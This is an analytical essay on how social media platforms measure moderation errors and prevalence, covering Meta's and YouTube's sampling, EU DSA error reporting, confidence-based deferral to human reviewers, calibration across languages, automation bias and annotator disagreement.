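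YouTube's policy was meant to lower exposure, but the company's own measure shows no decrease. The policy may still have helped, because the rate might have been higher without it. The harm from wrongful removals is fairly clear, but we can still only guess at the benefit.

Small changes in the rate deserve little weight. YouTube first gave 0.16–0.18% for the last quarter of 2020, while Barnett's table has 0.17–0.19%. This difference is as large as the change between the first two quarters of the year.

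Facebook had even less data. Measuring prevalence also takes reviewers, and Facebook had no second-quarter figures for violent content or adult nudity. It first published a figure for hate speech in the third quarter, so outsiders had no earlier one to compare it with. Its third-quarter figure for violent content was 0.05–0.06% of views, which it later corrected to about 0.07%, according to Meta's log of revisions.

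### One in ten removals

Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains how the company estimates its precision, the share of its removals that were correct. People judge whether each item in a sample of the content Meta acted on broke its rules, and Meta extrapolates from the results. The measure covers the majority of enforcement actions on Facebook and Instagram. In the third quarter of 2025, precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, it averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's report for that half-year.

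Sampling measures errors better than appeals do. In the last quarter of 2021, Facebook acted on about 133 million items other than spam and restored 1.9 million, which would imply an error rate of 1.4%. The sampled figures put the error rate several times higher, although they cover a different period and include spam, so the two are not strictly comparable.

Nightingale reported that Facebook wrongly removed 36.5 million items in the third quarter of 2025. These were less than 10% of its removals, so Facebook must have removed more than 365 million items in total. Instagram's 16.2 million wrongful removals were less than 13% of its total, which implies more than 124 million removals. Meta also put the mistakes at less than one in every thousand items that people posted. Both ratios are correct, but the lower one measures how likely Meta is to delete a given post by mistake. For someone whose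 post has already been removed, the relevant figure is about one in ten.

Neither figure tells users much about a particular rule, because the headline numbers in Meta's *Cross-Policy Data* combine all of them, and spam can dominate the total. In late 2021, spam made up 90% of the content that Facebook acted on. Suppose that precision was 98% for spam and only 50% for everything else:

| | Items acted on | Precision | Wrongful actions |
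|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1,200 million | 98% | 24 million |
| Everything else | 133 million | 50% | 66.5 million |
| Total | 1,333 million | 93% | 90.5 million |

The precision values are invented, but they show that a platform could truthfully report 93% overall even if only about half of its removals for hate speech, nudity and terrorism were correct. Meta says it avoids this problem when counting wrongful removals by estimating precision separately for each type of violation, multiplying each type's error rate by its number of removals, and adding the results. Where a category has too few samples, it uses the precision of a broader group. The separate estimates would be far more useful to outsiders than the average, particularly for judging which decisions software can safely make.

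### How often people are wrong

The error rate of human reviewers is a baseline for judging the software that replaced them. The best-known figure comes from a 2018 note on content governance by Zuckerberg, which the Dutch Ministry of Health (2020) later released with its correspondence. He put the rate at more than one in ten, depending on the type of content. He wrote that the vast majority of mistakes came from misapplying the details of the rules. A reviewer has to tell a gun for sale from a paintball gun, for example, or someone using a racial slur from someone condemning it.

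He did not explain how Facebook had measured the rate or give it for each type of content. Comparing it with Meta's 90% precision does not show that software and people are about equally good. A reviewer's error rate counts both wrongful removals and missed violations among the cases that reach a reviewer, while precision counts only removals. For example, a reviewer might judge 1,000 flagged posts and be wrong about 10% of the violations and 10% of the permitted posts.

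| | 300 of the 1,000 posts break a rule | 700 of the 1,000 posts break a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Removed correctly | 270 | 630 |
| Removed wrongly | 70 | 30 |
| Precision | 79% | 95% |

The same reviewer has a precision of 79% in one queue and 95% in the other. Meta's precision figures cover removals by both software and people, so they don't measure automation alone. A fair comparison would give the same random sample of posts to the software and to human reviewers, and check their decisions against the same careful labels.

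Those labels come from people, who also make mistakes. If labellers wrongly clear 10% of the posts that broke a rule, a system that never removed a permitted post would still have a measured precision of 90%. Some of the one in ten removals that Meta counts as mistakes may therefore be labelling mistakes. Labelling mistakes can also make measured precision too high, because a labeller who shares the original reviewer's misunderstanding of a rule will confirm a wrongful removal.

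To measure prevalence, Meta has at least two people label every sampled item, with a third to break ties. If each person is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority will be wrong only 2.8% of the time (all three in 0.1% of cases and exactly two in 2.7%). The gain disappears if everyone makes the same mistake, for instance because the guideline is ambiguous. To measure precision, Meta says only that two people "may" review a sample.

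On the same assumption, the first two labellers would disagree about 18% of the time. Meta's procedure must routinely produce the actual rate for each category, which would be a better guide to the difficulty of the work than one remark from 2018. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022) does not include this rate among its five metrics. The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the figures for those metrics for late 2021 and concluded that Meta had calculated them according to its stated criteria, but gave no opinion on whether Meta had labelled content correctly.

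Human reviewers can't have a 10% error rate on everything they label. If YouTube's raters were wrong about one in ten ordinary videos, the violative view rate would come out above 10%. It is around 0.2%, so they must wrongly label fewer than one in 500 permitted videos as violating. That is plausible, because nearly all the videos in a sample of views are obviously harmless, whereas reviewers normally see posts that people or software have already flagged. But the rate doesn't show how many violations the raters miss. If they miss half, the measured rate will be half the true one, and a larger sample won't correct this.

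Meta's experience suggests that labellers can miss a lot. In the last quarter of 2025, the measured prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent rise to better training for reviewers and changes in how they work. If the new labels are right and people were seeing the same amount of nudity as before, the old process had missed about a third of it. Alternatively, the retrained reviewers may just have been stricter.

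Meta had also attributed an earlier apparent rise in Instagram nudity, in the second quarter of 2025, to improved measurement, and said that views of such content had not actually increased. Having the retrained reviewers relabel an old sample would test such a claim.

YouTube's margins of error cover only chance variation in sampling, so they don't account for any of this. Its raters may have judged videos a little differently in the spring of 2020, with less support from colleagues and supervisors. A change in labelling half as large as Instagram's would have been enough to hide a substantial fall in exposure or create a false one.

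### When AI labels the samples

In March 2026 Meta announced that it was using AI to help measure prevalence, and that its next reports would reflect this. AI can label far more views than people can, which matters most for rare violations. With a much larger sample, Facebook could estimate the prevalence of suicide and self-injury content instead of giving only an upper limit of 0.05% of views. AI labelling would also have continued in the spring of 2020, when Facebook had no reviewers to spare for it. An unchanged model also applies the same standard from one quarter to the next, unlike reviewers who are retrained.

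In YouTube's method, as Barnett described it, a model only helps decide which views to sample, and people do the labeling. When a model does the labeling, its mistakes directly affect the result.

Using a model to label the sample is most dangerous when it resembles the model that enforces the rules. For example, an enforcement model might remove 70 of 100 rule-breaking posts with equal audiences and miss the other 30, perhaps because they use slang it doesn't recognise. Human labellers who recognise 90% of violations would find 27 of the 30, while a labelling model that doesn't recognise the slang either might find 6. Measured prevalence would then be more than three quarters lower than with human labellers, although users would see the same posts. Measured precision would be too high, because a labelling model that makes the same errors as the enforcement model will label its wrongful removals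 as correct.

Barnett thought in 2021 that judging videos could not easily be automated, especially with people working to evade predictable rules. Models have improved a lot since then, but evasion is still a problem. Someone who has learned to word a post to get past the enforcement model will probably also get it past a similar model used to measure prevalence.

In its report for the first half of 2026, Meta said the prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook had fallen from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credits large language models that closed gaps in enforcement, which may well be true. This was also the first report due to include AI-assisted measurement, so enforcement and measurement may have changed at the same time. If people labelled the earlier sample and AI labelled much of the later one, part of the fall could come from the change in labelling. Meta's claim that its AI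 makes fewer mistakes than its reviewers likewise depends on who decides what counts as a mistake.

Survey statisticians have a standard remedy, which is to let the model label everything and have people label a random part of the same sample without seeing its answers. The estimate is then:

prevalence = AI rate in the whole sample + (human rate − AI rate) in the part that people checked

Suppose an AI labels a million random views and finds violations in 0.15%. People check 100,000 of them and find violations in 0.18%, where the AI had found 0.14%. The corrected estimate is 0.15% + 0.04%, or 0.19%. On average, it equals what people would have found if they had labelled all million views, even if the AI has serious blind spots. A good AI makes the correction more precise, so fewer people are needed, but the method always needs some. It can't correct the people's own mistakes.

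### The error rates that European law requires

Platforms in the European Union must report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission's *DSA brings transparency*. The reporting template in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) has a section for accuracy indicators. The largest platforms first used the template in reports covering July to December 2025. Kieran Maynard's online dashboard combines the reports of 33 services and shows accuracy, precision and recall for each service and language.

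Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct, is less useful than precision or recall. If 0.2% of posts break a rule, software that removes nothing is 99.8% accurate but has zero recall. Recall, however, depends heavily on where a platform looks for the violations it missed. A company that checks only posts that users reported will miss the violations nobody reported, and will get a higher figure than one that samples all posts. Two platforms with the same published recall may therefore perform very differently.

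The first standardised reports have other weaknesses. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), by the Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, studied the reports of eight social networks and found that errors, gaps and inconsistent reporting still made them difficult to compare. Snapchat put 91% of the moderation decisions it made on its own initiative into an unclear "other" category, and Facebook did the same with 70%. Snapchat's reported notices about the sexual exploitation and abuse of minors fell from 50,000 a month to about 100 because the company had changed how it counted them.

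The law also requires platforms to disclose much less about human moderators than about software. Platforms must describe their moderators' qualifications and language skills, but the Danish centre's summary of the requirements includes an error rate only for automated tools. A regulator who learns the software's error rate in a language still doesn't know whether the reviewers it replaced made more or fewer errors.

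For small languages, even the software's error rate may be based on very little human labelling. Facebook and Instagram together reported 2,961 moderators who speak Spanish, but only three who speak Estonian, two who speak Latvian and one who speaks Maltese. Meta's procedure requires three people, two to label each item and a third to break ties, so Meta cannot follow it in Latvian or Maltese unless it finds labellers elsewhere.

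## Sorting cases by the model's confidence

A platform with two Latvian-speaking reviewers has to choose which Latvian posts they see. Platforms usually let software decide cases when the model's confidence is high and pass the rest to a person, a step researchers call deferral. This works only if the platform can use the model's scores to identify routine cases in advance.

A platform can sort flagged posts by the software's confidence in its judgments. Coverage is the share of cases that the software decides by itself, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases.

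| Posts | Number | Software's errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident 70% | 7,000 | 140 | 2% |
| Next 20% | 2,000 | 400 | 20% |
| Least confident 10% | 1,000 | 360 | 36% |

At 70% coverage, selective risk is 2% and reviewers get 3,000 posts. Raising coverage to 90% leaves reviewers with 1,000 posts, but the software makes 540 errors in 9,000 decisions, so selective risk triples to 6%.

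The better level of coverage depends on how accurate the reviewers are. If they misjudge 10% of the posts they receive, people and software together make 440 errors at 70% coverage and 640 at 90%. But posts that are hard for software may also be hard for people. If reviewers misjudge 25% of the posts they receive, the total falls from 890 errors at 70% coverage to 790 at 90%.

### From a score to a decision

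The platform first needs a confidence score for each post. A conventional classifier produces one directly. With a large language model, the platform can ask whether a post breaks a rule and read the probability the model assigns to each answer. It can also prompt the model for a numerical confidence rating, or repeat the question several times and see how often the answers agree.

Next, the platform compares the scores with people's judgments. If posts with a score of about 99% break the rule only 80% of the time, the model is overconfident in that range. The average of such gaps, weighted by the number of posts at each score, is the expected calibration error. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the model's log-odds by a number T, which pulls every score towards 50% if T is greater than one. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) fitted T for six general-purpose language models and got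 values from 2.7 to 9.0, so all six were overconfident. With a T of 2.7, a score of 99% becomes about 85%, and with a T of 9.0, about 62%. The correction reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. But it leaves the posts in the same order, so it can't help when a model's mistakes are among its most confident decisions.

Calibrated scores let the platform set two thresholds, with a band for human review between them. Write p for the probability that a post breaks a rule, C_FP and C_FN for the costs of a wrongful removal and a miss, as in the rule for a single threshold, and C_R for the cost of a review. If reviewers are always right, software should act alone only where its expected error costs less than a review:

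leave up if p < C_R / C_FN

remove if p > 1 − C_R / C_FP

Suppose a platform treats reviewing a post as a tenth as bad as either leaving up a violation or removing an acceptable post. Software then leaves up posts with less than a 0.1 probability of breaking the rules, removes those above 0.9, and sends the rest to reviewers. If leaving up a violation becomes ten times worse, the lower threshold drops to 0.01 and reviewers see many more posts that are probably harmless. Sending reviewers home narrows the range of posts that people review, because each remaining hour of review becomes more valuable. Once a review is half as bad as either error, both thresholds meet at 0.5 and no posts go to reviewers.

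The last step is to limit the cases sent to people to the number they can handle. If 3,000 posts fall inside the band and reviewers have time for 1,000, the platform must narrow the band or let posts wait. It also needs a rule for choosing which 1,000 posts the reviewers see.

### When a person would do better

Low confidence is a good reason to ask a person only if the person is likely to do better than the software. Suppose the software has an 80% chance of being right about each of two posts, so sorting by confidence treats them alike. The first contains slang that the available reviewer knows well and judges correctly 95% of the time. The second is in a language that the reviewer can read only through machine translation, and the reviewer is right 65% of the time.

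Learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Predict Responsibly*, also models the person's decisions. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, used samples of an expert's decisions to train a classifier that predicts the answer and a rejector that determines whether to pass the case to the expert. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) sets out a version in which the loss from deferring is the expert's error plus a fixed penalty for asking. If the penalty is 0.05 and every error counts as 1, deferring the slang post has an expected loss of 0.10, against 0.20 for letting the software decide. Deferring the translated post has an expected loss of 0.40, so the software should decide that case.

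This requires much more data than a threshold does. The platform needs to know what its reviewers would decide on all kinds of posts, but it mostly has their decisions on posts it already sends them. Reviewers also change. In March 2020 Facebook moved its most sensitive queues from contractors to its own employees, so a rejector trained on February's decisions would have modelled the contractors instead of the employees who replaced them. Later research addresses both problems. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with changing experts, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 2025 method for handling missing expert labels and uneven workloads.

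### Spending a fixed review budget

In *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested how a platform should choose which comments to send to moderators who have limited time. They trained versions of BERT, an early language model, to recognise toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages, then tested them on other Wikipedia comments and on comments from about 50 English-language news sites. The software could send between 0.1% and 20% of comments to a simulated moderator who was always right.

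They compared two ways to fill that budget. One sent the comments with the highest toxicity scores, as many real systems did. The other sent the most uncertain comments, using p(1 − p), which is largest when the score is 0.5. What matters is the share of reviewed comments that software would have got wrong, since:

combined accuracy = software's accuracy + share reviewed × share of reviewed comments that software had wrong

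If moderators review 10% of comments and correct the 40% of those that software got wrong, accuracy rises by four percentage points. Kivlichan and colleagues reported that sending moderators the comments the software was least sure about, rather than those it rated most toxic, raised the share of reviews that caught an error by more than 30 percentage points. The software was usually right about the most toxic comments, so checking those first wasted moderators' time. The advantage in errors caught per review disappeared when moderators reviewed a larger share of comments (about 2% or more on the news sites), but ranking by uncertainty still gave the better overall result.

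Switching from Wikipedia to news comments hurt the models' performance much more than the choice of ranking helped it. On Wikipedia, a toxic comment had a 97% chance of scoring higher than a permitted one, but on the news sites it had only a 78% chance. Accuracy still rose, from 92% to 96% for the standard model, because a smaller share of the news comments were toxic. A platform that tracked only accuracy could therefore have thought its software was improving.

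### How well language models' confidence predicts their mistakes

Hu tested language models on about 1,400 English items from seven safety benchmarks, half of them harmful. The table shows what happens if a model decides only the half of the items it is most confident about. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Errors on all items | Errors on the most confident half | Errors on the least confident half |
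|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% | 22.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% | 26.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 24.7% | 39.7% |

Confidence was informative for every model, but much more so for some than for others. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest pooled calibration error of the five models in Hu's main ranking, but it got about a quarter of the items wrong in the half it was most confident about. A platform that chose its model by calibration could easily pick the wrong one. The models are all small, open and well behind today's best, so their error rates are a poor guide to how a current leading model would perform.

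Of the two main ways to read a model's confidence, stated confidence was better calibrated for all six models, but the probability of the answer ranked mistakes better for all six. Ranking matters more for deferral, because a platform can correct poor calibration afterwards. But answer probabilities aren't available for some commercial models. OpenAI hides them for GPT-5.4 mini, which Hu included for comparison, so a platform using that model would have to rely on stated confidence.

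Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a second, much simpler model to predict when a language model's moderation decision was wrong. The simpler model used the language model's answer probabilities, its stated confidence, and whether it had chosen one of two "inconclusive" answers, one for missing evidence and one for an unclear rule. Most of the researchers work for Zefr, a company that uses such systems.

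On English text, the second model cut the number of reviews by more than half. GPT-4o mini made 150 errors in a test set of about 900 decisions. The published scores imply that the best single signal caught 117 of these errors and needed 331 reviews, while the second model caught 105 and needed 148.

The financial savings are smaller than they look. Bachar and colleagues report a cost of $38 with the second model, against $127 with no review. But their formula adds a cost for each error that gets through and also subtracts one for each error caught, so it counts caught errors twice. They assume that a review costs 64% as much as an error. If caught errors count only once, the cost falls only to about $118 with the second model, and it rises to about $207 with the best single signal. At that price per review, deferral saves money only if about two thirds of the deferred decisions would have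 been wrong.

On short videos in 12 languages, the second model ranked GPT-4o mini's errors better than any single signal did, but it ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's errors worse. Each of these test sets contained only 45 errors, so small differences may be due to chance. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised their confidence without improving calibration.

### One threshold in many languages

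*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 language models that return a probability for each possible decision, using matching items in 14 languages on tasks that included content safety. Outside English, accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points on average, but confidence fell by only 1.8. As a result, a confidence threshold that gave 95% accuracy among automatic decisions in English gave 90.6% in Swahili and 90.0% in Tamil. The error rate in Tamil was double that in English, even though software decided fewer cases in Tamil.

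Overconfidence grew most on safety tasks in Swahili, by 11.6 points. Accuracy on human-translated toxicity items fell by 37 points in Swahili and 20 in Thai. It fell less on items translated by a language model, probably because those translations stay close to the English. A platform that tests its software on machine-translated posts may therefore overestimate how well the software works in other languages.

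Du and colleagues brought average accuracy back to 93.7% by resetting the threshold with only 50 labelled items in each language, and to 94.7% with 200. The extra reviewing is a larger burden than the labelling. To keep 95% accuracy, people would have to judge 40% of cases in Tamil, compared with 15% in English, while software decided the rest. Platforms often have the fewest reviewers in the languages that would need the most human review under this method.

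Stated confidence may be an especially poor guide in such languages. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.56 for stated confidence on knowledge questions in African languages, compared with 0.43 for answer probabilities. In English, the two errors were about equal.

Sharing one review budget across languages can also leave some languages with much less review than others. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (Hossen, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), small models passed their least confident answers to larger ones in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. When answers in all four languages were ranked together by confidence, the share passed on differed by up to 30 percentage points between languages. Giving each language the same quota removed the difference with little loss of accuracy. The study used very small models on general tasks, but a platform could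 check its own review queues for the same difference. Some difference is reasonable if the software makes more mistakes in one language, but not if it is just more overconfident in another.

### Mistakes made with high confidence

A review band catches a mistake only if the post's score falls inside it. Llama-3.1-8B, the least accurate model in Hu's comparison, flagged 85% of harmless items, and its confidence on these items differed from its accuracy by an average of 73 percentage points. For example, it flagged a sentence about how hard and freeing it was to come out to one's parents. OLMo-2-7B had the opposite weakness, missing harmful items such as a statement that public schools should not admit disabled children. Kivlichan and colleagues warned that models that rely too much on particular words can be confidently wrong about reclaimed slurs or posts that argue against abuse.

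A model that was well calibrated can make confident mistakes when new subjects appear. Suppose 1,000 posts a day score 0.95 for breaking a ban on selling medical masks, and 950 of them do break it. Then volunteers begin sewing masks for hospitals, and 500 of their posts a day get the same score. The software now removes 1,500 posts a day, and its precision drops from 95% to 63%. Every score is still 0.95, so none of the volunteers' posts reaches a reviewer. In March 2020, subjects, slang and rules all changed in the same weeks that reviewers left, so platforms came to depend on their models' scores when there was less reason to trust them.

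In principle, a model could give lower confidence to text unlike anything in its training data. Kivlichan and colleagues tried several methods designed to do this. With standard training, all were within two percentage points of the ordinary model at telling toxic news comments from permitted ones, so none solved the problem of unfamiliar material.

People who want to get around a filter cause a different kind of confident mistake, because they look for wordings that the model scores as harmless. Somebody who tries ten spellings of a slur and sees nine posts disappear knows to use the tenth spelling next time. The remaining post scored below the lower threshold, so no reviewer will see it unless a user reports it. Once other people copy the spelling, the same gap in the model lets through many posts, all with low scores.

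### The Colombian police cartoon

Matching software can remove the wrong post even when the match is almost certain, because a match shows that two images are the same, not that the decision about the first one was right. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) gives an unusually detailed example.

In September 2020 a Facebook user in Colombia posted a drawing that resembled the national police crest but showed three officers beating a person on the ground. The drawing broke no rule, but sixteen months later Meta removed it because it matched an image in a bank of material linked to criminal organisations. Meta explained that a reviewer had added the image to the bank by mistake, although two reviewers were supposed to agree before adding one.

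The bank also caused the removal of the same cartoon from other accounts. Users appealed 215 of these removals and won 210 times, a success rate the Oversight Board gave as 98%. Appeals are normally a poor guide to the overall error rate, but the two can be compared here because Meta eventually reversed all the other removals as well, so the true error rate was apparently 100%. The five failed appeals also provide a rare measure of how often second reviewers uphold a wrongful removal, which was about 2% here. The rate could be much higher for posts that are harder to judge than one recognisable drawing.

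The number of people affected is not public. Meta barred the Board from publishing the total number of removals, saying the figure didn't accurately reflect the quality of its matching systems.

Meta's system for detecting banked images with many successful appeals raised an alert around the time of the removal, but the cartoon was still in the bank a month later, when the Board brought up the case. Meta could have acted after a few appeals. If the cartoon had broken the rules, and second reviewers wrongly reversed 5% of correct removals, the chance of the first three appeals all succeeding would have been about 1 in 8,000.

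Meta responded in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* that it was building ways to flag such images for another review. It was also testing a "hygiene sweep" that uses appeals to find the causes of wrongful removals. These measures should help, but they depend on people being able to appeal. In the spring of 2020 Instagram users made no appeals, so a mistake like this one could have continued without raising an alert.

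### Reviewers who follow the software

Deferral also depends on reviewers judging doubtful cases independently. People tend to follow a machine's decision even when other information contradicts it, a tendency the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls automation bias. Suppose reviewers working alone misjudge 10% of deferred posts, while the software misjudges 30%. If reviewers simply adopt the software's decision in 40% of cases, their error rate rises from 10% to 18%.

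In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested this with 450 people in Germany, who reported illegal posts in a simulated social media feed and chose the law that each post broke. Some participants saw a single AI suggestion with a reason, and others saw arguments for and against several laws. The researchers deliberately made some of the AI's advice wrong.

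| | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single suggestion | 87% | 46% |
| Arguments for and against | 82% | 74% |

By these figures, the single suggestion gives better results only if the AI is wrong in less than about 14% of cases. Its error rate may be that low across all the posts on a platform, but is unlikely to be that low among the doubtful ones. In Hu's test, Gemma-2-9B was wrong about 26% of the items in its less confident half. A single suggestion is therefore least suitable for the cases that a platform defers, although it is faster, with a median decision time of 204 seconds compared with 236 seconds with the arguments.

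Small features of the review tool can make the problem worse. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. When participants had to enter a correction for each error they flagged, they accepted more wrong figures, and a bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference. A platform that asks reviewers to justify a decision only when they overrule the software should expect them to overrule it less. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found that people estimating used-car prices followed an AI's advice more when they saw that its separate assessments of the photos and the specifications agreed, even though agreement didn't make the advice more likely to be right in that experiment. A moderation tool that reports separate verdicts on an image and its caption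 could mislead reviewers in the same way.

None of these participants was a professional moderator, and professionals may be harder to mislead. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested specialists on tasks from their own work. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the relevant cases, compared with 9.0% for the general public. However, *Power Echoes* (2026) cites earlier research in which moderators relied too much on algorithmic suggestions, and notes that heavy workloads impair their attention. Moderators are probably less prone to this bias than people recruited online for a few minutes, but that doesn't mean they are immune.

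A platform can measure how much the software's verdict influences its reviewers by hiding the verdict in a random half of deferred cases and comparing the decisions. If reviewers agree with the software much more often when they can see its verdict, some of that agreement is imitation. When a platform trains the next version of its software on decisions that reviewers copied from the current one, it teaches the new version the same mistakes.

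### Why reviewers should also see confident decisions

A platform that sends reviewers only doubtful cases can't directly measure how often its confident decisions are wrong. To measure this, it can also send them a small random sample of the confident decisions, without showing them the software's verdict. In the mask example, reviewers checking 50 removals with a score of 0.95 would find two or three mistakes on a normal day and about 18 once the volunteers' posts arrived, so a single day's sample would be enough to reveal the problem.

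Random checks correct fewer errors than ordinary reviews, but they show whether the model's error rate on high-confidence posts has changed. In the first example, careful reviewers could correct about 72 errors by checking 200 of the posts the model was least confident about, but only about four by checking 200 of those it was most confident about. If the error rate in the second group had risen from 2% to 6%, the sample would contain about 12 errors instead of four. If 300 random checks find no errors, the platform can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%.

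At least part of the selection has to be random. If a platform checks only posts that spread widely or that users report, people evading the filter can stay in small groups where nobody complains, but they can't plan around a random check. The platform can still check some posts more often, such as those in languages where it has little data, if it weights the results as YouTube does when it samples views.

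Even a good random sample of posts would probably have missed the Colombian cartoon. If the cartoon accounted for one in every 100,000 removals, a check of 1,000 removals would have had about a 1% chance of including it. To find mistakes like this, a platform should instead sample the images in its matching banks and recheck most often those that cause the most removals.

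## Cases on which people disagree or context decides

Sorting by confidence treats a post as hard only when the model's confidence is low. A post can also be hard because people disagree about it, because the decision depends on facts outside it, or because a mistake would do great harm. No single score can identify all of these cases, and they need different remedies.

An error rate also applies only to a group of posts, because software gets any single post either right or wrong. A photograph of a bare breast may belong to a group that software judges correctly 98% of the time and still be misjudged. If a routine case is one that software can decide at an acceptable error rate, then whether a post is routine depends partly on which other posts the platform groups it with. The other factors are the rule, the information the software has, and how many errors the platform will accept.

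### Four kinds of difficulty

A model trained on little Maltese may give a plain death threat in that language a middling score, but a Maltese speaker will recognise it in seconds. The post is hard to classify only for the model, so a better model or a reviewer who knows the language solves the problem.

When a gay man jokingly uses a slur about himself, gay readers can disagree about whether the word is acceptable, even if the model is confident and everyone knows the facts. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of such reclaimed language, argues that this disagreement is not noise. Asking more reviewers would measure the split more precisely but not resolve it. The platform has to decide whose view to follow or write a more specific rule.

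Sometimes a post doesn't contain enough information for a moderation decision. Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, discusses the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead". An American may read it as an affectionate name for a Green Bay Packers fan, and a Dutch reader as an insult from the Second World War. To choose between these readings, a reviewer needs to know who wrote the sentence and for whom. Similarly, neither a human reviewer nor software can tell from an intimate photograph alone whether the person in it agreed to its publication.

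Finally, a post in which somebody says they intend to kill themselves tonight deserves a person's attention because a mistake could lead to their death. This is true even if the software classifies the post with high confidence, reviewers all agree about it, and it contains all the context they need.

Difficulty and stakes can therefore vary separately:

| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
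| Easy to decide | The hundredth copy of an advert for fake sunglasses | An exact copy of a known child abuse image |
| Hard to decide | A rude remark between football fans that may be a joke | A video of a killing that may be propaganda or evidence of a war crime |

A platform with few reviewers should give them the cases where review prevents the most harm, which are not always the hardest ones. The benefit of a review is roughly the harm a mistake would do multiplied by how much the reviewer lowers the chance of one compared with the software. Suppose that for the football remark, a reviewer lowers the chance of error from 40% to 30%, and a mistake does 1 unit of harm. The review then prevents 0.1 units of harm on average. For the abuse image, a reviewer might lower the chance of error only from 0.5% to 0.1%, but if a mistake does 100 units of harm, the review prevents 0.4 units, four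 times as much, even though the case is easier.

### How disagreement limits accuracy

Researchers usually score a classifier against the label that most annotators chose for each post. This hides how many people would disagree even with a classifier that matched every one of those labels.

Suppose that 70% of readers find each of 50 comments toxic, 20% find each of another 200 toxic, and nobody objects to the other 750. Software that always follows the majority removes the 50 and leaves up the rest. Its precision and recall are both 100% when measured against the majority labels, but against each reader's own opinion, its precision is 70% and its recall is 47%. Recall is low because more than half of all objections concern the 200 comments the software leaves up. Its decisions still match 94.5% of all opinions, since nobody objects to most of the comments.

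Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, measured this effect in real datasets. They first separated lasting disagreement from carelessness, using cases where the same annotator had judged the same item more than once. If annotators depart from their usual answer with probability p, two of their answers will differ with probability r, where:

r = 2p(1 − p)

In a set of 1.8 million online comments from Google's Jigsaw unit, annotators contradicted themselves 29% of the time on comments where opinion was split about 60 to 40. That makes p about 18%. The share of people who really hold an opinion is then:

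corrected share = (observed share − p) / (1 − 2p)

The correction changes a split of 60 to 40 to about 65 to 35, so most of the disagreement on such comments remains. Gordon and colleagues then drew labels at random from the corrected opinions and used them to score a popular toxicity model and a hypothetical classifier that always gives the majority's answer.

| | Real model, majority labels | Real model, individual opinions | Majority classifier, individual opinions |
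|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of ranking a toxic comment above a permitted one | 97% | 73% | 73% |
| Precision | 53% | 51% | 77% |
| Recall | 83% | 50% | 49% |

Gordon and colleagues describe the majority classifier's scores as the highest any classifier could achieve, which is true of overall accuracy but not of every measure here. Software can always raise recall by removing more comments, and it could rank comments better by estimating what share of people find each one toxic instead of answering only yes or no. Still, when two people disagree about a comment, software can't agree with both of them.

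The problem is much smaller for questions with a factual answer. The majority classifier matched 99.7% of corrected opinions on which meaning of a word a sentence used, and 91% on what object a picture showed. It matched about 80% on whether web pages contained adult material and 63% on whether articles were credible, though the credibility test covered only 50 articles.

These results probably overstate the problem for a platform with detailed rules, because Jigsaw's annotators gave their opinion on whether a comment was toxic, whereas a trained reviewer decides whether it breaks a written rule. But rules and training don't always produce agreement. Gordon and colleagues cite one study in which a definition of hate speech did little to make annotators agree, and another in which moderators of a popular forum disagreed on 29% of removed posts.

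### Choosing whose opinion counts

If no decision can satisfy everyone, a platform can at least choose openly whose opinion its software should predict. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built a system for this. They trained a model on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five annotators from a pool of 17,280. The model learned to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment, rather than a single majority answer.

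The user then specifies the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men, with a certain number of Black members. The software repeatedly draws juries of that kind from the annotators, predicts each juror's rating and reports the verdict of the median jury. It also shows how often a different draw would have changed the result. A platform could use one jury for comments about religion and another for comments about women.

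Eighteen moderators of online communities composed juries for the software to imitate in the experiment. These juries had 2.9 times the proportion of non-white members and 31.5 times the proportion of non-binary members found among the annotators who had implicitly determined the labels in a large existing dataset. Imitating the juries instead of the annotators changed 14% of the software's decisions on the same comments.

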